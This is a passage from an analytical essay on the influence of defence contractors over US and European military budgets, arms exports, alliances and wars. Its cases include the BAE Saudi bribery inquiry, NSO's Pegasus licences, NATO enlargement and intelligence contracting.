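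Firms also appear to lobby harder when money is short. In *Doing More for Less?*, Ağca, Igan and colleagues (2025) studied the automatic budget cuts of March 2013, known as sequestration. Firms with little exposure to the cuts reduced their lobbying, while firms with a lot to lose maintained or increased theirs, apparently to win a larger share of a smaller total. This fits the idea that firms compete mostly over shares. Because the budget changed the lobbying in this case, a link between lobbying and spending does not by itself show that lobbying affected spending.

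When firms lobby on opposite sides, at least one has to lose. The Pentagon planned to buy a second type of engine for the F-35 fighter, to compete with Pratt & Whitney's, but later decided it did not need one. Pratt & Whitney and the second engine's developers, General Electric and Rolls-Royce, all greatly increased their lobbying, and the House and Senate disagreed over whether to fund the second engine. General Electric and Rolls-Royce kept the project in dispute for years after the Pentagon rejected it, but they did not stop the Pentagon from ending it in 2011.

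### A giant that lost

Curtiss-Wright is the best-known case of a large contractor that failed. Its sales had reached only $49 million by 1939. During the Second World War it became one of the largest contractors in the world, employing 180,000 people and building 143,000 aircraft engines and 146,000 propellers, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Curtiss-Wright Corporation*. It then failed to sell the military any of its post-war aircraft designs and shut most of its plants.

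In a study published in 2000, the political scientist Eugene Gholz used Curtiss-Wright's exit from the aircraft business after 1945 to challenge the theory of the military-industrial complex. If size and wartime contacts were enough to win contracts, the armed forces would have kept the company building aircraft. It had far more factories and workers than most of the firms that beat it, and its closures put people out of work in several states. The Cold War was also about to create the largest peacetime market for military aircraft in US history.

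A simpler explanation is that the military wanted better aircraft than the company's and could get them from other firms. The company had led the industry in the 1930s, but HistoryNet lists a run of dead-end designs in the 1940s, from the XP-60 fighter of 1940 to the XP-87 Nighthawk of 1946. In 1943, a Senate committee under Harry Truman, the future president, also criticised the company for poor management and inferior products at an engine plant in Ohio.

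Defenders of the theory can reply that Curtiss-Wright lost to other contractors, so the industry as a whole lost nothing. Adams's iron triangle does not imply that every firm survives. The case is a problem only for the stronger claim that a big firm can keep its contracts whatever it builds. Curtiss-Wright was also unlucky to be looking for orders in the late 1940s, when the budget was at its post-war low and the armed forces had dozens of aircraft makers to choose from. Today the Pentagon has very few, and would find it much harder to let one of them go. Gholz's case is good evidence that political weight could not make up for bad aircraft in a competitive market, but weaker evidence about a market with only one or two sellers.

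### What a former official is worth

The latest official count of former Pentagon staff at contractors is in *Post-Government Employment Restrictions*, a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. It covers 14 major contractors, which in 2019 employed 1,718 people who had left senior or acquisition (buying) jobs at the Pentagon since 2014. *1,700 Former Acquisition Officials Moved on to Defense Contractors, Report Finds* (2021) reports that 1,616 of them were former acquisition officials and 102 had been generals, admirals or senior civilians.

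The 1,718 who joined these firms were 1.7% of the 100,660 senior and acquisition officials who left the Pentagon in those years. But a firm doesn't need many, because one former admiral who knows how the Navy will judge a bid may be more useful to it than fifty engineers.

GAO had earlier counted 2,435 such officials at 52 contractors in 2006. The later total covers far fewer firms, so the difference does not show a decline. GAO estimated that at least 422 of the officials in the earlier count could have worked on contracts related to their former agencies, and that at least nine could have worked on contracts they had overseen in government. Federal law permanently bars former officials from trying to influence their old agency over a project they worked on, but it does not stop them from advising their new employer.

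The watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO) reports in *New Report Exposes Path of Top Pentagon Officials to Pentagon Contractors* that the top 20 contractors had hired at least 645 former senior officials, military officers, members of Congress and senior legislative staff as of 2018. Nearly 90% of them worked as lobbyists. This total is smaller than GAO's but more worrying, because many of the people GAO counted probably went on doing technical or administrative work. Ağca and Igan count at least 97 former members of Congress who lobbied for the largest defence companies between 2003 and 2014.

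None of these counts measures what a former official is worth to the firm. Ağca and Igan's figures on company directors come closest. After the 2001 attacks, the typical firm with Pentagon ties on its board gained $767,000 more in contracts than the typical firm without them. These directors included several former under secretaries of defence who had overseen weapons buying. The gap is larger than for lobbying or donations, though it comes from the smallest group of firms. Former officials may also choose firms they expect to do well. An under secretary who knows what the Pentagon is about to buy can join a company that makes it, and that company's contracts would have grown without him.

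Two studies of lobbyists in general, both cited by Ağca and Igan in 2015, suggest that clients pay largely for access. Vidal, Draca and Rosen found that lobbyists with ties to a senator lose significant revenue when that senator leaves office. Their knowledge of policy doesn't change when the senator leaves, so the fall in income must largely reflect the loss of a contact. Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi found that lobbyists switch to new issues when a member of Congress they are connected to changes committees, as one would expect if access matters more than expertise. Neither result shows that access changes votes, since clients may overestimate what it does for them, and a senator may take a friend's call and then vote as he would have anyway.

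Counts of hires also leave out officials who treated a firm leniently in the hope of a job but never got one. Nor can they show how many officials bargain hard to impress a future employer.

### How legislators vote

If contractors influence Congress through jobs, lawmakers with more military work in their districts should vote for more military spending. Researchers tested this repeatedly in the 1970s and found little evidence for it. Ray (1981) reviews this work in *Defense Department Spending and "Hawkish" Voting in the House of Representatives*. Senators from states with unusually heavy military spending were slightly more likely to be hawks, but party and ideology probably mattered more. Studies of the House gave the idea little support, in line with Rosen's volume.

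Ray's example of Robert Leggett, a California Democrat, may explain why. Leggett was one of the House Armed Services Committee members most eager to cut military spending, but he lobbied hard for the naval shipyard and air base in his area and said he would not end work on a submarine that employed 8,000 people in his district. A study that scored members on how hawkish they were across many votes would rate him a dove and miss that local spending decided his position on the one vote that mattered to the shipyard. Political scientists distinguish between serving constituents and serving the agency, in this case the Pentagon. The early studies mostly looked for members serving the Pentagon, but contractors can protect a particular weapon with the help of members who are only serving their constituents.

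Seiglie and Xiang reached a similar conclusion in a 2021 study, summarised by the War Prevention Initiative, of House votes on military spending from 2011 to 2013. Party explained most of the differences in how members voted. On one annual defence bill, 104 of the 120 members who voted no were Democrats. Members from districts with more veterans and lower unemployment were more likely to support military spending, and those from districts with more graduates were more likely to support cuts. Industry donations made support more likely, but mattered less than party or the make-up of the district. Having an arms plant or a base in the district made no apparent difference. The unemployment finding does not fit the jobs explanation well, because lawmakers should value military jobs most where unemployment is high.

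Journalists and campaigners often compare the donations that supporters and opponents of a bill received. In Responsible Statecraft's *Pols loaded with industry cash vote up military budget*, House members who voted for the fiscal year 2024 defence bill had taken, on average, four times as much from the arms industry as those who voted against it. In the Senate the ratio was five to one. The gap was five to one among House Republicans and seven to one among House Democrats, so party alone does not explain it. But donors favour members who already agree with them, and seven of the top ten House recipients sat on the Armed Services Committee. Members who oppose military spending on principle may also turn the money down.

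Thorpe (2014), in *The American Warfare State*, argues that researchers missed the effect of local jobs because most of them asked only whether a district had military work, while Thorpe asks how much the district relies on it. A weapons plant with 2,000 workers is a small part of the economy of Los Angeles, where a laid-off engineer can find another job. The same plant in a rural county might support most of the shops and pay much of the local tax, so a lawmaker from that county has far more to lose.

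Thorpe also had better data than earlier researchers. In the introduction to *The American Warfare State*, she explains that they had information on bases and shipyards but little on private weapons firms and even less on their subcontractors. She listed where the leading firms had facilities and used federal contract records and mapping software to trace spending to subcontractors. Contracts and subcontracts reached every state and most congressional districts, and had spread into rural and semi-rural areas, where they accounted for a disproportionate share of jobs. Lawmakers from areas that depended on this work pressed for continued military spending. According to Thorpe, they did so whatever their views on national security.

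Thorpe's list of reliant districts includes some with few defence facilities. For 2005 and 2006, Thorpe lists Wyoming, with three, and South Dakota, with two, as well as an Alabama district with 17. The listed districts were represented by both Republicans and Democrats. Thorpe's measure of dependence is sensible, and it could explain why studies that simply looked for a plant found nothing.

Sparsely populated districts tend to be more conservative and to have more veterans, and Seiglie and Xiang found that veterans and party both predict support for military spending. Thorpe's result therefore depends on how well the statistics can separate a district's reliance on arms work from its other characteristics. She acknowledges that local money is only part of the explanation. In *How the American military economy promotes bipartisan support for large defense budgets*, Thorpe (2016) also gives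 weight to Americans' insulation from the effects of war and to the threats they perceive, and she observes that areas which benefited from military investment after the Second World War now mostly vote Republican. If military investment helped make these areas Republican, controlling for party would hide part of its effect, but if they would have become Republican anyway, not controlling for party would exaggerate it.

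Military bases are a good comparison because they are government property and need no contractor. *The Political Economy of Rising Defense Costs* (Reilly, 2024) describes how Congress resisted closing them. In 1965 the House Armed Services Committee tried to give itself and its Senate counterpart the power to block closures. A later law made closures so difficult that the Pentagon closed none between early 1979 and 1985. Since 1988 an independent commission has drawn up a list that politicians must accept or reject as a whole. Reilly cites the political scientist James Lindsay's finding that local interests shape votes on bases more than votes on weapons.

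So lawmakers will fight for local jobs even when no private firm is lobbying them. This probably explains some of what looks like contractor influence over weapons. It still counts as influence by the definition used here, because a firm's presence in the district changes the vote, but banning donations and lobbyists would do little to stop it. Thorpe notes that prime contractors also have wide discretion over where to place subcontracts, and that researchers suspect them of spreading the work to attract political support.

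Studies of committees are also hard to interpret because members choose where to sit. Reilly reports work by Carsey and Rundquist, who found that members join the House defence committees because of their constituents' interests, and that those constituents then receive more military benefits. Higher spending in committee members' districts therefore doesn't show that the committee sent all the money there, since some of it was there before the members joined. Cohen, Coval and Malloy's test has the advantage of following what happens after a promotion.

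### The size of the budget

The most dramatic claim about the total budget appears in Public Citizen's *Military-Industrial Complex Clinches Nearly 450,000% Return on Investment*. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, looked at votes in June 2022 on the defence bill for fiscal year 2023. President Biden had asked for $813 billion. The House Armed Services Committee voted to add $37.5 billion and its Senate counterpart $45 billion. Members of the two committees who voted for the increases had received $10,165,344 from the defence sector during that election cycle. The division is:

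$45,000,000,000 ÷ $10,165,344 ≈ 4,427

The $45 billion is about 443,000% of the donations, or 450,000% if the donations are rounded to $10 million. This is not a return on investment, because part of the money would go on soldiers' pay, fuel and other costs rather than to contractors. If contractors took 54%, their average share in recent years, they would have $24.3 billion of extra revenue. If 8% of that were profit, they would make about $1.9 billion, or 191 times the donations, a return of about 19,000%. That figure leaves out the more than $120 million that the sector spent on lobbying in 2022, some of which must have gone on lobbying for the same bill.

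More importantly, the calculation assumes that Congress would have added nothing if firms had donated nothing. The return should count only the increase that the donations caused:

return = (actual increase − increase without donations) × contractors' share × profit margin ÷ donations − 1

The committees might have added the same $45 billion without any donations, because Russia had invaded Ukraine four months earlier and high inflation had reduced what the president's request would buy. In that case the donations gained the firms nothing, and the return on their $10 million was −100%. The public record is equally consistent with a return of −100% and one of 19,000%.

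The donations could still have been a good investment. At the same share and margin, firms would break even if their donations caused about $235 million, or roughly 0.5 per cent, of the increase. No one could detect an effect that small in two committee votes.

Public Citizen also reports that members who voted yes received more than three times as much on average as those who voted no ($151,722 against $42,967). Much of this gap comes from combining the two chambers. Senators raise far more than House members, and the Senate committee voted 25 to 1 in favour, so the yes group contains nearly all the senators. Within the House committee, the 42 members who voted yes received about $71,200 on average, 1.7 times the $42,300 average for the 17 who voted no. Stephanie Bice of Oklahoma voted yes and received nothing. Neither vote was close. Defeating the increase would have required 13 of the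 42 supporters in the House committee to switch sides, and 12 of the 25 in the Senate committee.

A falling budget is a better test of contractors' influence, because firms then have the most to lose. Military spending grew by 40% between 1980 and 1985, according to *The Myths of the Last Supper* (Mullins, 2025), and the number of industries that sold at least a tenth of their output to the military rose from 21 in 1977 to 45 in 1985. Many of these industries had lost civilian customers to foreign competitors and depended more on the Pentagon than before. As in 1945, the industry's size did not prevent cuts. Spending fell by 17% under President George H. W. Bush, and the budget for fiscal year 1994 cut it by almost 8% more in real terms.

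At a 1993 dinner that one guest later named "the Last Supper", Deputy Defence Secretary William Perry showed 20 to 25 executives a graph of how many companies the smaller budget could support. He encouraged them to merge and offered to refund some of the cost of restructuring, an offer that became known as "payoffs for layoffs". By the end of the decade, mergers had left five very large prime contractors.

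Mullins, a former Pentagon adviser, disputes the common view that the dinner caused the mergers, which would make them an effect of government policy. She cites an estimate that the number of companies supplying the military in key sectors fell by about two thirds between 1982 and 1987, while budgets were rising. She also cites Brady and Greenfield, who concluded that the industry would have consolidated with or without the Pentagon's explicit approval, and Hensel, who found that defence mergers tracked mergers in the wider economy more closely than they tracked military spending. The Pentagon probably sped up the process, and by Mullins's account it helped some mergers avoid antitrust challenges that were warranted. Either way, the companies were adapting to budget cuts they had failed to prevent.

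Critics of the industry can accept all this and still say that the cuts would have been deeper without the industry's influence. President Bush's defence secretary, Dick Cheney, wanted to cancel whole programmes, but Congress stopped him. President Clinton's officials stretched out production instead of cancelling weapons, and revived some that the previous administration had tried to end. Thorpe claims that Congress did not eliminate a single weapon production line after the fall of the Soviet Union, although defence secretaries and senior officers testified that many were no longer needed. Gholz and Sapolsky, in *Restructuring the U.S. Defense Industry*, argue that the cuts were less extreme than many people believed, and that the industry still had surplus capacity because of "Congress's pork barrel instincts" rather than security needs. Gholz evidently does not think that security explains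 everything, although he used Curtiss-Wright to argue against the theory of the military-industrial complex.

These accounts are consistent if the total budget depends mostly on the threat, while local interests protect particular production lines. When a smaller budget has to cover too many lines, the military buys each weapon slowly and at a high unit cost, as the pricing calculation for an idle plant implies. The budget could have fallen further if Congress had let the lines close, but no one can say by how much.

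Thorpe also argues that threats alone cannot explain the long-run level of military spending. After the wars of the early 2000s, it reached as much as $700 billion a year, more in inflation-adjusted dollars than at any time since the Second World War, although no rival was spending anything comparable. Part of the increase reflects higher prices. Reilly calculates that between 1947 and 2020 the prices the Pentagon paid rose about 1.3 times as much as prices in the economy as a whole, so adjusting for ordinary inflation overstates how much more the military was buying. Reilly attributes the faster rise partly to politicians, officials and contractors who gain from high costs. If that is right, contractors also influence spending through prices. Other economists give more weight to the growing complexity of weapons or, in a study of Norway, to manufacturing productivity.

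The mergers may also have given firms more reason to care about the size of the total budget. When three firms with 2% of Pentagon contracts each merge into one firm with 6%, the merged firm can expect $6 million from a $100 million increase in contracts, where each of its predecessors could expect $2 million. It also has fewer rivals to take contracts from. This does not prove that the large prime contractors have raised the budget since the 1990s, but it is a reason not to assume that the industry would lose an argument over cuts again, as it did in 1993.

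## Contractors and foreign policy: arms sales, alliances and war

Foreign policy also depends on other governments' aims, so a firm that can save an aircraft programme in Congress may still have little influence over relations with Russia or Saudi Arabia. There is strong evidence that firms promote particular exports, mixed evidence that they shape alliances and long-term military plans, and weak evidence that they cause wars. Critics of the arms industry often treat these three claims as one.

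In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Justin Gorkowski, a US Army major, calls the defence industry an increasingly important driver of US foreign policy. Most of his examples are purchases, such as Congress buying more jets than the Navy originally requested, and they don't show that these purchases changed how the United States treats any other country.

### Selling abroad

Arms firms openly promote their exports, and their governments usually help them. In October 2025 the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, went to Ankara to sign an £8 billion sale of 20 Typhoon fighters to Turkey. BAE Systems, Britain's largest arms firm, builds the Typhoon with partners in Germany, Italy and Spain. The government wanted the jobs and closer ties with Turkey, so it might have pursued the sale just as hard without BAE's lobbying. BAE's influence is easier to see in cases where officials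 wanted something that the company did not.

That happened over Saudi Arabia, which has bought British military aircraft since the 1980s under a series of contracts called Al-Yamamah. In July 2004 the Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which prosecutes complex fraud and bribery, began investigating whether BAE had paid bribes in connection with them. BAE has always said that the Saudi state approved any payments, which would make them lawful commissions.

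In October 2005 the SFO ordered BAE to disclose its payments to agents. BAE's lawyers asked the Attorney General, the minister who supervises the SFO, to halt the inquiry, according to the High Court's *Corner House Research v Director of the Serious Fraud Office* (2008). They argued that continuing would damage relations with Saudi Arabia and that Britain would almost inevitably lose its largest export contract in a decade, a sale of Typhoons. The Cabinet Secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant, then wrote in support of the relationship with Saudi Arabia, citing the aircraft sales, counter-terrorism and stability in the Middle East. In January 2006 the Attorney General and the SFO's director decided to continue the inquiry.

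By July 2006 the SFO was about to gain access to Swiss bank accounts. The claimants in the later court case alleged that Prince Bandar bin Sultan, a senior Saudi official, then told the prime minister's chief of staff that Saudi Arabia would cancel the Typhoon contract and end its close intelligence and diplomatic relationship with Britain unless the inquiry was stopped. The judges relied on this account because the government did not dispute it, though they noted that Prince Bandar had not had a chance to give his own.

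Officials at first resisted the threat. The Attorney General wrote in October that it would not be right to drop a sound case because of it. The SFO's assistant director observed that the same arguments had been made the year before, and that the feared consequences had not followed. But between late November and mid-December, the British ambassador to Saudi Arabia told the SFO's director, Robert Wardle, that "British lives on British streets were at risk", and Prime Minister Tony Blair wrote to the Attorney General urging him to reconsider. Wardle ended the inquiry on 14 December 2006, saying that he had given no weight to commercial interests.

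In 2005 BAE asked officials to stop the inquiry, and they did not. A year later the same officials stopped it on much the same grounds, and the main difference was the Saudi threat. This is unusually good evidence that BAE's own lobbying was not enough. Nothing in the court's account of the facts suggests that BAE asked the Saudis to make the threat.

The importance of the arms sale is harder to judge, because the Saudis threatened to cancel the contract and to stop sharing intelligence at the same time. An international convention against bribery forbade officials to consider Britain's economic interest or its relations with another state, so they had a legal reason to describe their concern as national security, whatever their motive. Blair's letter argued from security but admitted that the Typhoon negotiations were "of concern" to him. Still, the threat to the contract had not stopped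 the inquiry in 2005, when ministers presented the danger to counter-terrorism as less immediate. The Saudi government most likely got the inquiry stopped by playing on British fears of terrorism.

BAE's position still mattered because two decades of arms sales had given Saudi Arabia something it could withdraw. The Cabinet Secretary had called the aircraft programme a cornerstone of the relationship between the two countries. Selling weapons can make the seller depend on the buyer, and Saudi Arabia used Britain's dependence to protect itself and, incidentally, BAE.

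The courts could not settle whether Wardle was right. In April 2008 the High Court held that he had acted unlawfully, because it thought an official may submit to a threat only when there is no alternative. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reversed this in July. Lord Bingham said the issue was whether the law allowed the decision, not whether it was right, according to the New Law Journal's *Law Reports* (2008). The Lords unanimously held that the law did allow it, but Baroness Hale did not accept that Wardle could have made no other decision (Bingham, Hoffmann and colleagues, *Opinions of the Lords of Appeal*, 2008). Neither the judges nor Wardle could independently check how great the danger was, so they relied on the ambassador and ministers.

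Stopping the British inquiry did not end BAE's legal trouble. In 2010 it pleaded guilty in the United States, though not to bribery itself. The charges included conspiring to make false statements about its compliance with anti-bribery law, and BAE paid a $400 million fine, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *BAE Systems PLC Pleads Guilty and Ordered to Pay $400 Million*. PBS's *BAE Will Pay $450 Million to Settle Long-Running Bribery Case* (2010) reported that the charge related to the Saudi deal and to smaller ones with the Czech Republic and Hungary.

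### When the state uses the firm

Governments can also use a firm's exports for their own purposes. NSO Group, an Israeli company, sells foreign police and intelligence agencies its Pegasus software, which can secretly take over a mobile phone and copy its messages. Israel's defence ministry must license each export.

Ronen Bergman and Mark Mazzetti reported in The New York Times in January 2022 that Israel had used these licences in its diplomacy. Mexico and Panama moved towards Israel's position in important United Nations votes after gaining access to Pegasus. Israel tried to repair relations with the United Arab Emirates by letting it buy Pegasus after Israeli agents killed a Hamas official in Dubai. When Saudi Arabia's licence lapsed in 2020, the crown prince phoned Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, and the defence ministry renewed it. Israel would not let NSO sell Pegasus to Ukraine,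 reportedly because it feared angering Russia.

NSO wanted to sell to Ukraine but could not, because Israel's foreign policy overrode the firm's commercial interest. Where Israel approved a sale, both the state and the firm gained, so their interests are difficult to separate. The United Nations votes are also uncertain evidence of what Pegasus achieved, since a government that wants good relations with Israel may both buy Israeli software and vote with Israel.

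NSO nevertheless had some influence, because Pegasus gave Israel one more thing to offer countries that did not formally recognise it. But NSO had little control over what Israel did. Any government that licenses exports can similarly approve or block them to serve its foreign policy, as the United States does with advanced AI chips.

### The Lockheed executive and NATO

In the 1990s critics accused American arms firms of pushing NATO to expand into eastern Europe to create customers. The main evidence was that Bruce Jackson worked on strategy at Lockheed Martin while serving as president of the US Committee to Expand NATO. New members would have to make their equipment compatible with the alliance's. An official of the industry's trade association valued the market for fighters alone at $10 billion and said that whoever got in first would "have a lock for the next quarter-century", according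 to *Expanding Nato Means Boon For Arms Makers*, a 1997 New York Times report reprinted in The Spokesman-Review.

The timing makes it unlikely that Jackson's committee caused the policy. The Polish and Czech presidents appealed to President Clinton in April 1993 (Goldgeier, 2016, *The U.S. Decision to Enlarge NATO*). In January 1994 Clinton said publicly that the question was no longer whether NATO would take new members but when and how. House Republicans put enlargement in their election programme that September. Jackson offered to set up a committee only in October 1996 (Rosner, 2019, *Winning Congressional and Public Support for NATO Enlargement*), although the Hudson Institute's *Bruce Jackson* dates his presidency of it from 1995.

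The Pentagon, Lockheed's biggest customer, had also preferred the Partnership for Peace, a looser scheme of military cooperation that put off any promise to defend new countries. Clinton's national security adviser and a few other civilians overcame its reluctance. That reluctance fits poorly with an iron triangle, in which the military and its contractors would be expected to want the same thing.

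The committee had more chance to influence the Senate, which had to approve the treaty change by two thirds of the members voting. It hosted dozens of gatherings where lawmakers met central European leaders, and its Republican organisers had good contacts in the Senate, which their party controlled. Rosner, who ran the administration's ratification campaign and so had reason to praise an ally, calls its work vital, but he also gives a fair account of the extent of the opposition. Of 68 North American newspapers that took a position, 34 opposed enlargement, 13 wanted to delay the vote and 21 were in favour.

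The Senate approved the admission of Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic by 80 votes to 19 in April 1998. Approval needed 66 votes, so 15 supporters would have had to change sides to defeat it. Goldgeier lists several causes besides the committee, including low cost estimates, an agreement that gave Russia a voice but no veto, and the Republicans' belief that enlargement was their own idea. Any one of these might have been unnecessary. The Senate would very probably have admitted the three countries without Jackson, though perhaps by a smaller margin.

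The vote was closer on an amendment to bar further new members for at least three years. It failed by 59 votes to 41, and ten more votes in favour would have passed it. The committee could have had more effect on this vote, but the ban might have expired before the next countries joined in 2004. Rosner thinks defeating the amendment made later rounds less controversial, and if he is right, the committee's contribution lasted beyond the first vote.

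Whether Jackson was acting for Lockheed is also disputed. He told Euromoney, in the profile *Bruce Jackson*, that Lockheed had funded none of his organisations and that eastern Europe was a tiny market compared with Singapore or Israel. The American Prospect's *Minister Without Portfolio* reports his claim that Lockheed disapproved of the work and tried to fire him, but describes this as hard to believe because the company made him a vice president in 1999. Lockheed may simply have tolerated the campaign because it cost little and might help sales.

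The sales came slowly. Poland bought 48 of Lockheed's F-16 fighters in 2003, but the Czech Republic and Hungary leased Gripens from Sweden instead. (Evans's profile mistakenly states that all three bought F-16s.) BAE had helped to market the Gripen, and these leases were the smaller deals covered by its guilty plea in the United States. Lockheed did better later, when Poland ordered 32 F-35s in 2020 and the Czech Republic ordered 24 in 2024. By then both countries had been in NATO for more than 20 years, and Russia had become a much greater danger to them.

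The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute reported in March 2025 that arms imports by NATO's European members more than doubled between 2015–19 and 2020–24, and that the American share rose from 52% to 64%. Russia's invasion of Ukraine explains most of the growth, but not why the extra orders went so heavily to the United States rather than to European factories. American firms had suitable weapons to sell, and many buyers wanted to keep Washington committed to their defence.

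### Whose money, and for which firms

European arms makers would like more of that money to stay in Europe. In 2015 Elżbieta Bieńkowska, the EU commissioner for industry, set up a Group of Personalities to advise on whether the EU should pay for military research, which it had not previously done on any scale. Its 16 members included politicians, heads of research institutes, and executives of Airbus, BAE Systems, Finmeccanica (now Leonardo), Indra, MBDA and Saab, all firms that stood to receive the funding.

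The group's report of February 2016 recommended €3.5 billion for military research between 2021 and 2027. In June 2017 the European Commission launched the European Defence Fund and proposed €500 million a year for research after 2020, which is also €3.5 billion over seven years. This match is much better evidence of influence than the firms' presence on the panel, because it connects their advice to a particular decision. The final budget gave the fund nearly €8 billion, but most of that was for developing equipment. Research received about €2.7 billion, less than the group had recommended.

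The idea was older than the panel. European heads of government had agreed in December 2013 that the EU should start preparing for military research. After the panel reported, Britain voted to leave the EU, which removed the government most wary of EU defence projects, and Americans elected Donald Trump, who had questioned NATO's value. The Commission chose the panel's members and may have picked people who would endorse what it already wanted to do. If so, Commission officials were using the firms to persuade national governments. The panel probably helped settle the fund's size and terms, but had less to do with whether it would exist.

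The question of who gets the money returned with much larger sums in May 2025, when the EU created SAFE, a €150 billion loan programme for buying weapons. SAFE generally limits components from outside the EU, Ukraine and a few closely associated countries to 35% of a product's cost. European firms gain from this rule and argued for buying European, while American officials objected to American firms being shut out. But governments had their own reasons to want to depend less on the United States. It had suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine for some days that March, and Ukraine's army also relied on Starlink, a satellite network owned by an American company. As with Congress and the Pentagon's budget, the military threat explains the total well, and firms had most to gain from arguing over how it was divided.

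### What contractors' money buys at think tanks

Firms can affect alliances and long-term plans less directly by funding research that officials read. This funding is tiny compared with their contract revenue but important to the organisations that receive it.

In a 2023 study for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours less use of military force, Ben Freeman examined which think tanks appeared in press coverage of American military aid to Ukraine. He found that 85% of the think-tank mentions in three leading newspapers went to organisations with arms-industry funding. He also found that more than three quarters of the leading think tanks whose donors he could identify took such funding, so reporters choosing among them at random would have produced a figure not very far below 85%. Freeman did not claim to have shown that the funding caused the think tanks' positions.

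To tell whether donations shape a think tank's positions or simply follow them, researchers would need to see whether the positions changed after a donation began, or whether analysts avoided subjects that might offend a donor. Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas (2022) looked for this kind of avoidance in nuclear weapons policy by interviewing think-tank staff and grant managers. Some described self-censorship, and some said that analysts with unwelcome views found it harder to get or keep work in the field. Interviews can't show how common this is, but they show how money might narrow a debate without anyone changing their mind.

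Eric Lipton and Brooke Williams reported in The New York Times in 2016 that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington had met with its donors, including the drone maker General Atomics, while preparing a report on drones. The report recommended easing American limits on drone exports, and CSIS staff discussed its recommendations with officials and congressional aides. The government relaxed the limits in 2015. CSIS said that its conclusions were its own and that it did not lobby. Officials may already have been inclined to relax the limits, because allies were asking for drones and Chinese firms were willing to sell them. The case is better evidence that donors influenced the advice than that the advice changed the policy.

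### Whether firms cause wars

Proving that firms cause wars takes much more than showing that a firm profited from one. Critics most often cite the 2003 invasion of Iraq, partly because Vice President Dick Cheney had run Halliburton, whose subsidiary KBR earned billions of dollars supplying the troops. These facts are a good reason to examine how KBR got its contracts, but they are little evidence of why President Bush went to war.

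Jackson also helped to set up the Committee for the Liberation of Iraq, which campaigned for the invasion. He told The American Prospect that people in the White House had said, "We need you to do for Iraq what you did for NATO", so by his account the government approached him. The committee began its work in November 2002, a month after Congress had authorised the use of force. He had also left Lockheed that year.

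Jackson then drafted a statement in which ten eastern European countries, all hoping to join NATO, supported the American case against Iraq. He advised them that signing would help their applications. The statement caused a serious quarrel with France, and Slovenia's prime minister later called signing it a mistake. Jackson had real influence on diplomacy as a private citizen, but it came from his contacts in Washington and his access to foreign leaders, which he kept after leaving Lockheed. Fear of Russia also gave the countries a strong motive of their own.

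A banker who worked on the financing of Poland's F-16s told Evans everyone understood that the American government backed the loan on good terms in return for Poland's support in Iraq. Jackson denied that the purchase affected Poland's decision. If the banker was right, Washington used a Lockheed sale to gain an ally for a war it had already decided to fight, much as Israel reportedly used sales of Pegasus.

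Officials could have interpreted the attacks of September 2001 in several ways. In *The Military-Industrial Complex and US Military Spending After 9/11*, Cox (2014) argues that planning groups with close ties to contractors had already prepared one interpretation after the Cold War, when the industry faced large cuts. This doctrine held that the main danger came from "rogue states" with weapons of mass destruction. It justified keeping weapons designed for a war with the Soviet Union, and later justified attacking a state in response to a crime by a terrorist network.

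Cox proposes to test this by looking for contractors, military agencies, sympathetic lawmakers and industry-funded planning groups in the making of strategy after the attacks. But these groups take part in nearly all American military planning, so they would have been involved in any case. A better test would compare their recommendations with those made at the same time by officials without ties to the industry. Cox also accepts that the industry's influence is not automatic. In the 1970s some large business groups opposed increases in military spending that pro-military groups wanted. Business opinion shifted after the crises of 1979, which included the Iranian revolution and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

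The doctrine may still have mattered. A government in a crisis tends to choose among ideas that have already been developed, and firms can help fund some ideas and not others. But several leading advocates of invading Iraq had believed for years that the United States should remove Saddam Hussein, and would not have needed arms makers to suggest it.

Most contractors do not need a war to make money. A firm that builds fighters or missile defences can earn a steady income from governments that fear one. A war would increase spending on fuel, wages and repairs, which may leave less for the next generation of aircraft. Firms that feed and house troops abroad have a more direct interest in fighting. Showing that either kind of firm caused a war would require evidence that an official who had opposed it or been undecided came to support it because of what the firm said or did. No such evidence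 is publicly known for the Iraq war.

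## The intelligence-industrial complex

In the United States, private firms help intelligence agencies write the threat assessments that officials read before deciding on wars, alliances and weapons. In *Spies for Hire* (2008), the journalist Tim Shorrock calls these firms and the agencies together the intelligence-industrial complex. In his account, senior officials leave the agencies to do much the same work for contractors at higher pay, so much of the country's intelligence expertise ends up in private companies.

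Firms have long built equipment for American spies. Lockheed made the U-2 spy plane for the CIA, and IBM and Cray made codebreaking computers for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. *The Corporate Takeover of U.S. Intelligence* (Shorrock, 2007) traces the wider use of contractors to the 1990s, when commercial software and satellites overtook the agencies' own and Congress cut defence and intelligence budgets by about 30%. Zegart (2023) cites a former intelligence chief who put the cut to intelligence alone at 23%. After the attacks of September 2001 the agencies needed thousands of analysts quickly, and many people with the right skills and security clearances already worked for contractors. Contract awards rose from about $20 billion in 2001 to $42 billion in 2003 and stayed near that level until at least 2006.

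### Contractors at the next desk

Intelligence contractors mostly work inside the agency, whereas an aircraft maker builds its product in its own factory. Officials distinguish "core" contract staff, who do the agency's own kind of work beside its employees, from cooks, cleaners and guards. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Intelligence Community and Its Use of Contractors* (2015), 73% of core contract staff worked on government premises in fiscal year 2007. About 27% supported spying operations and the collection of intelligence, and 19% supported analysis. The Nation's *Outsourcing Intelligence* describes CIA contractors, known inside the agency as "green badgers", who recruited and ran spies and wrote reports that other parts of the government read.

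US rules allow only government employees to do "inherently governmental" work, such as deciding foreign policy, but contractors may do work that closely supports it. If the president wants to know whether a country is building a nuclear weapon, a contractor might sort thousands of satellite images, choose the twenty that seem to matter and draft the paragraph that explains them. A government employee then approves the paragraph, but bases that decision on the twenty images the contractor chose.

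Contractors who produce intelligence assessments have more influence through their expertise than an engineer who advises on a radar. Officials can test the radar to check the engineer's advice, but they can't easily test an assessment, because it is often their best evidence on its subject. Contractors who work in the same room as officials can also reach them without a lobbyist.

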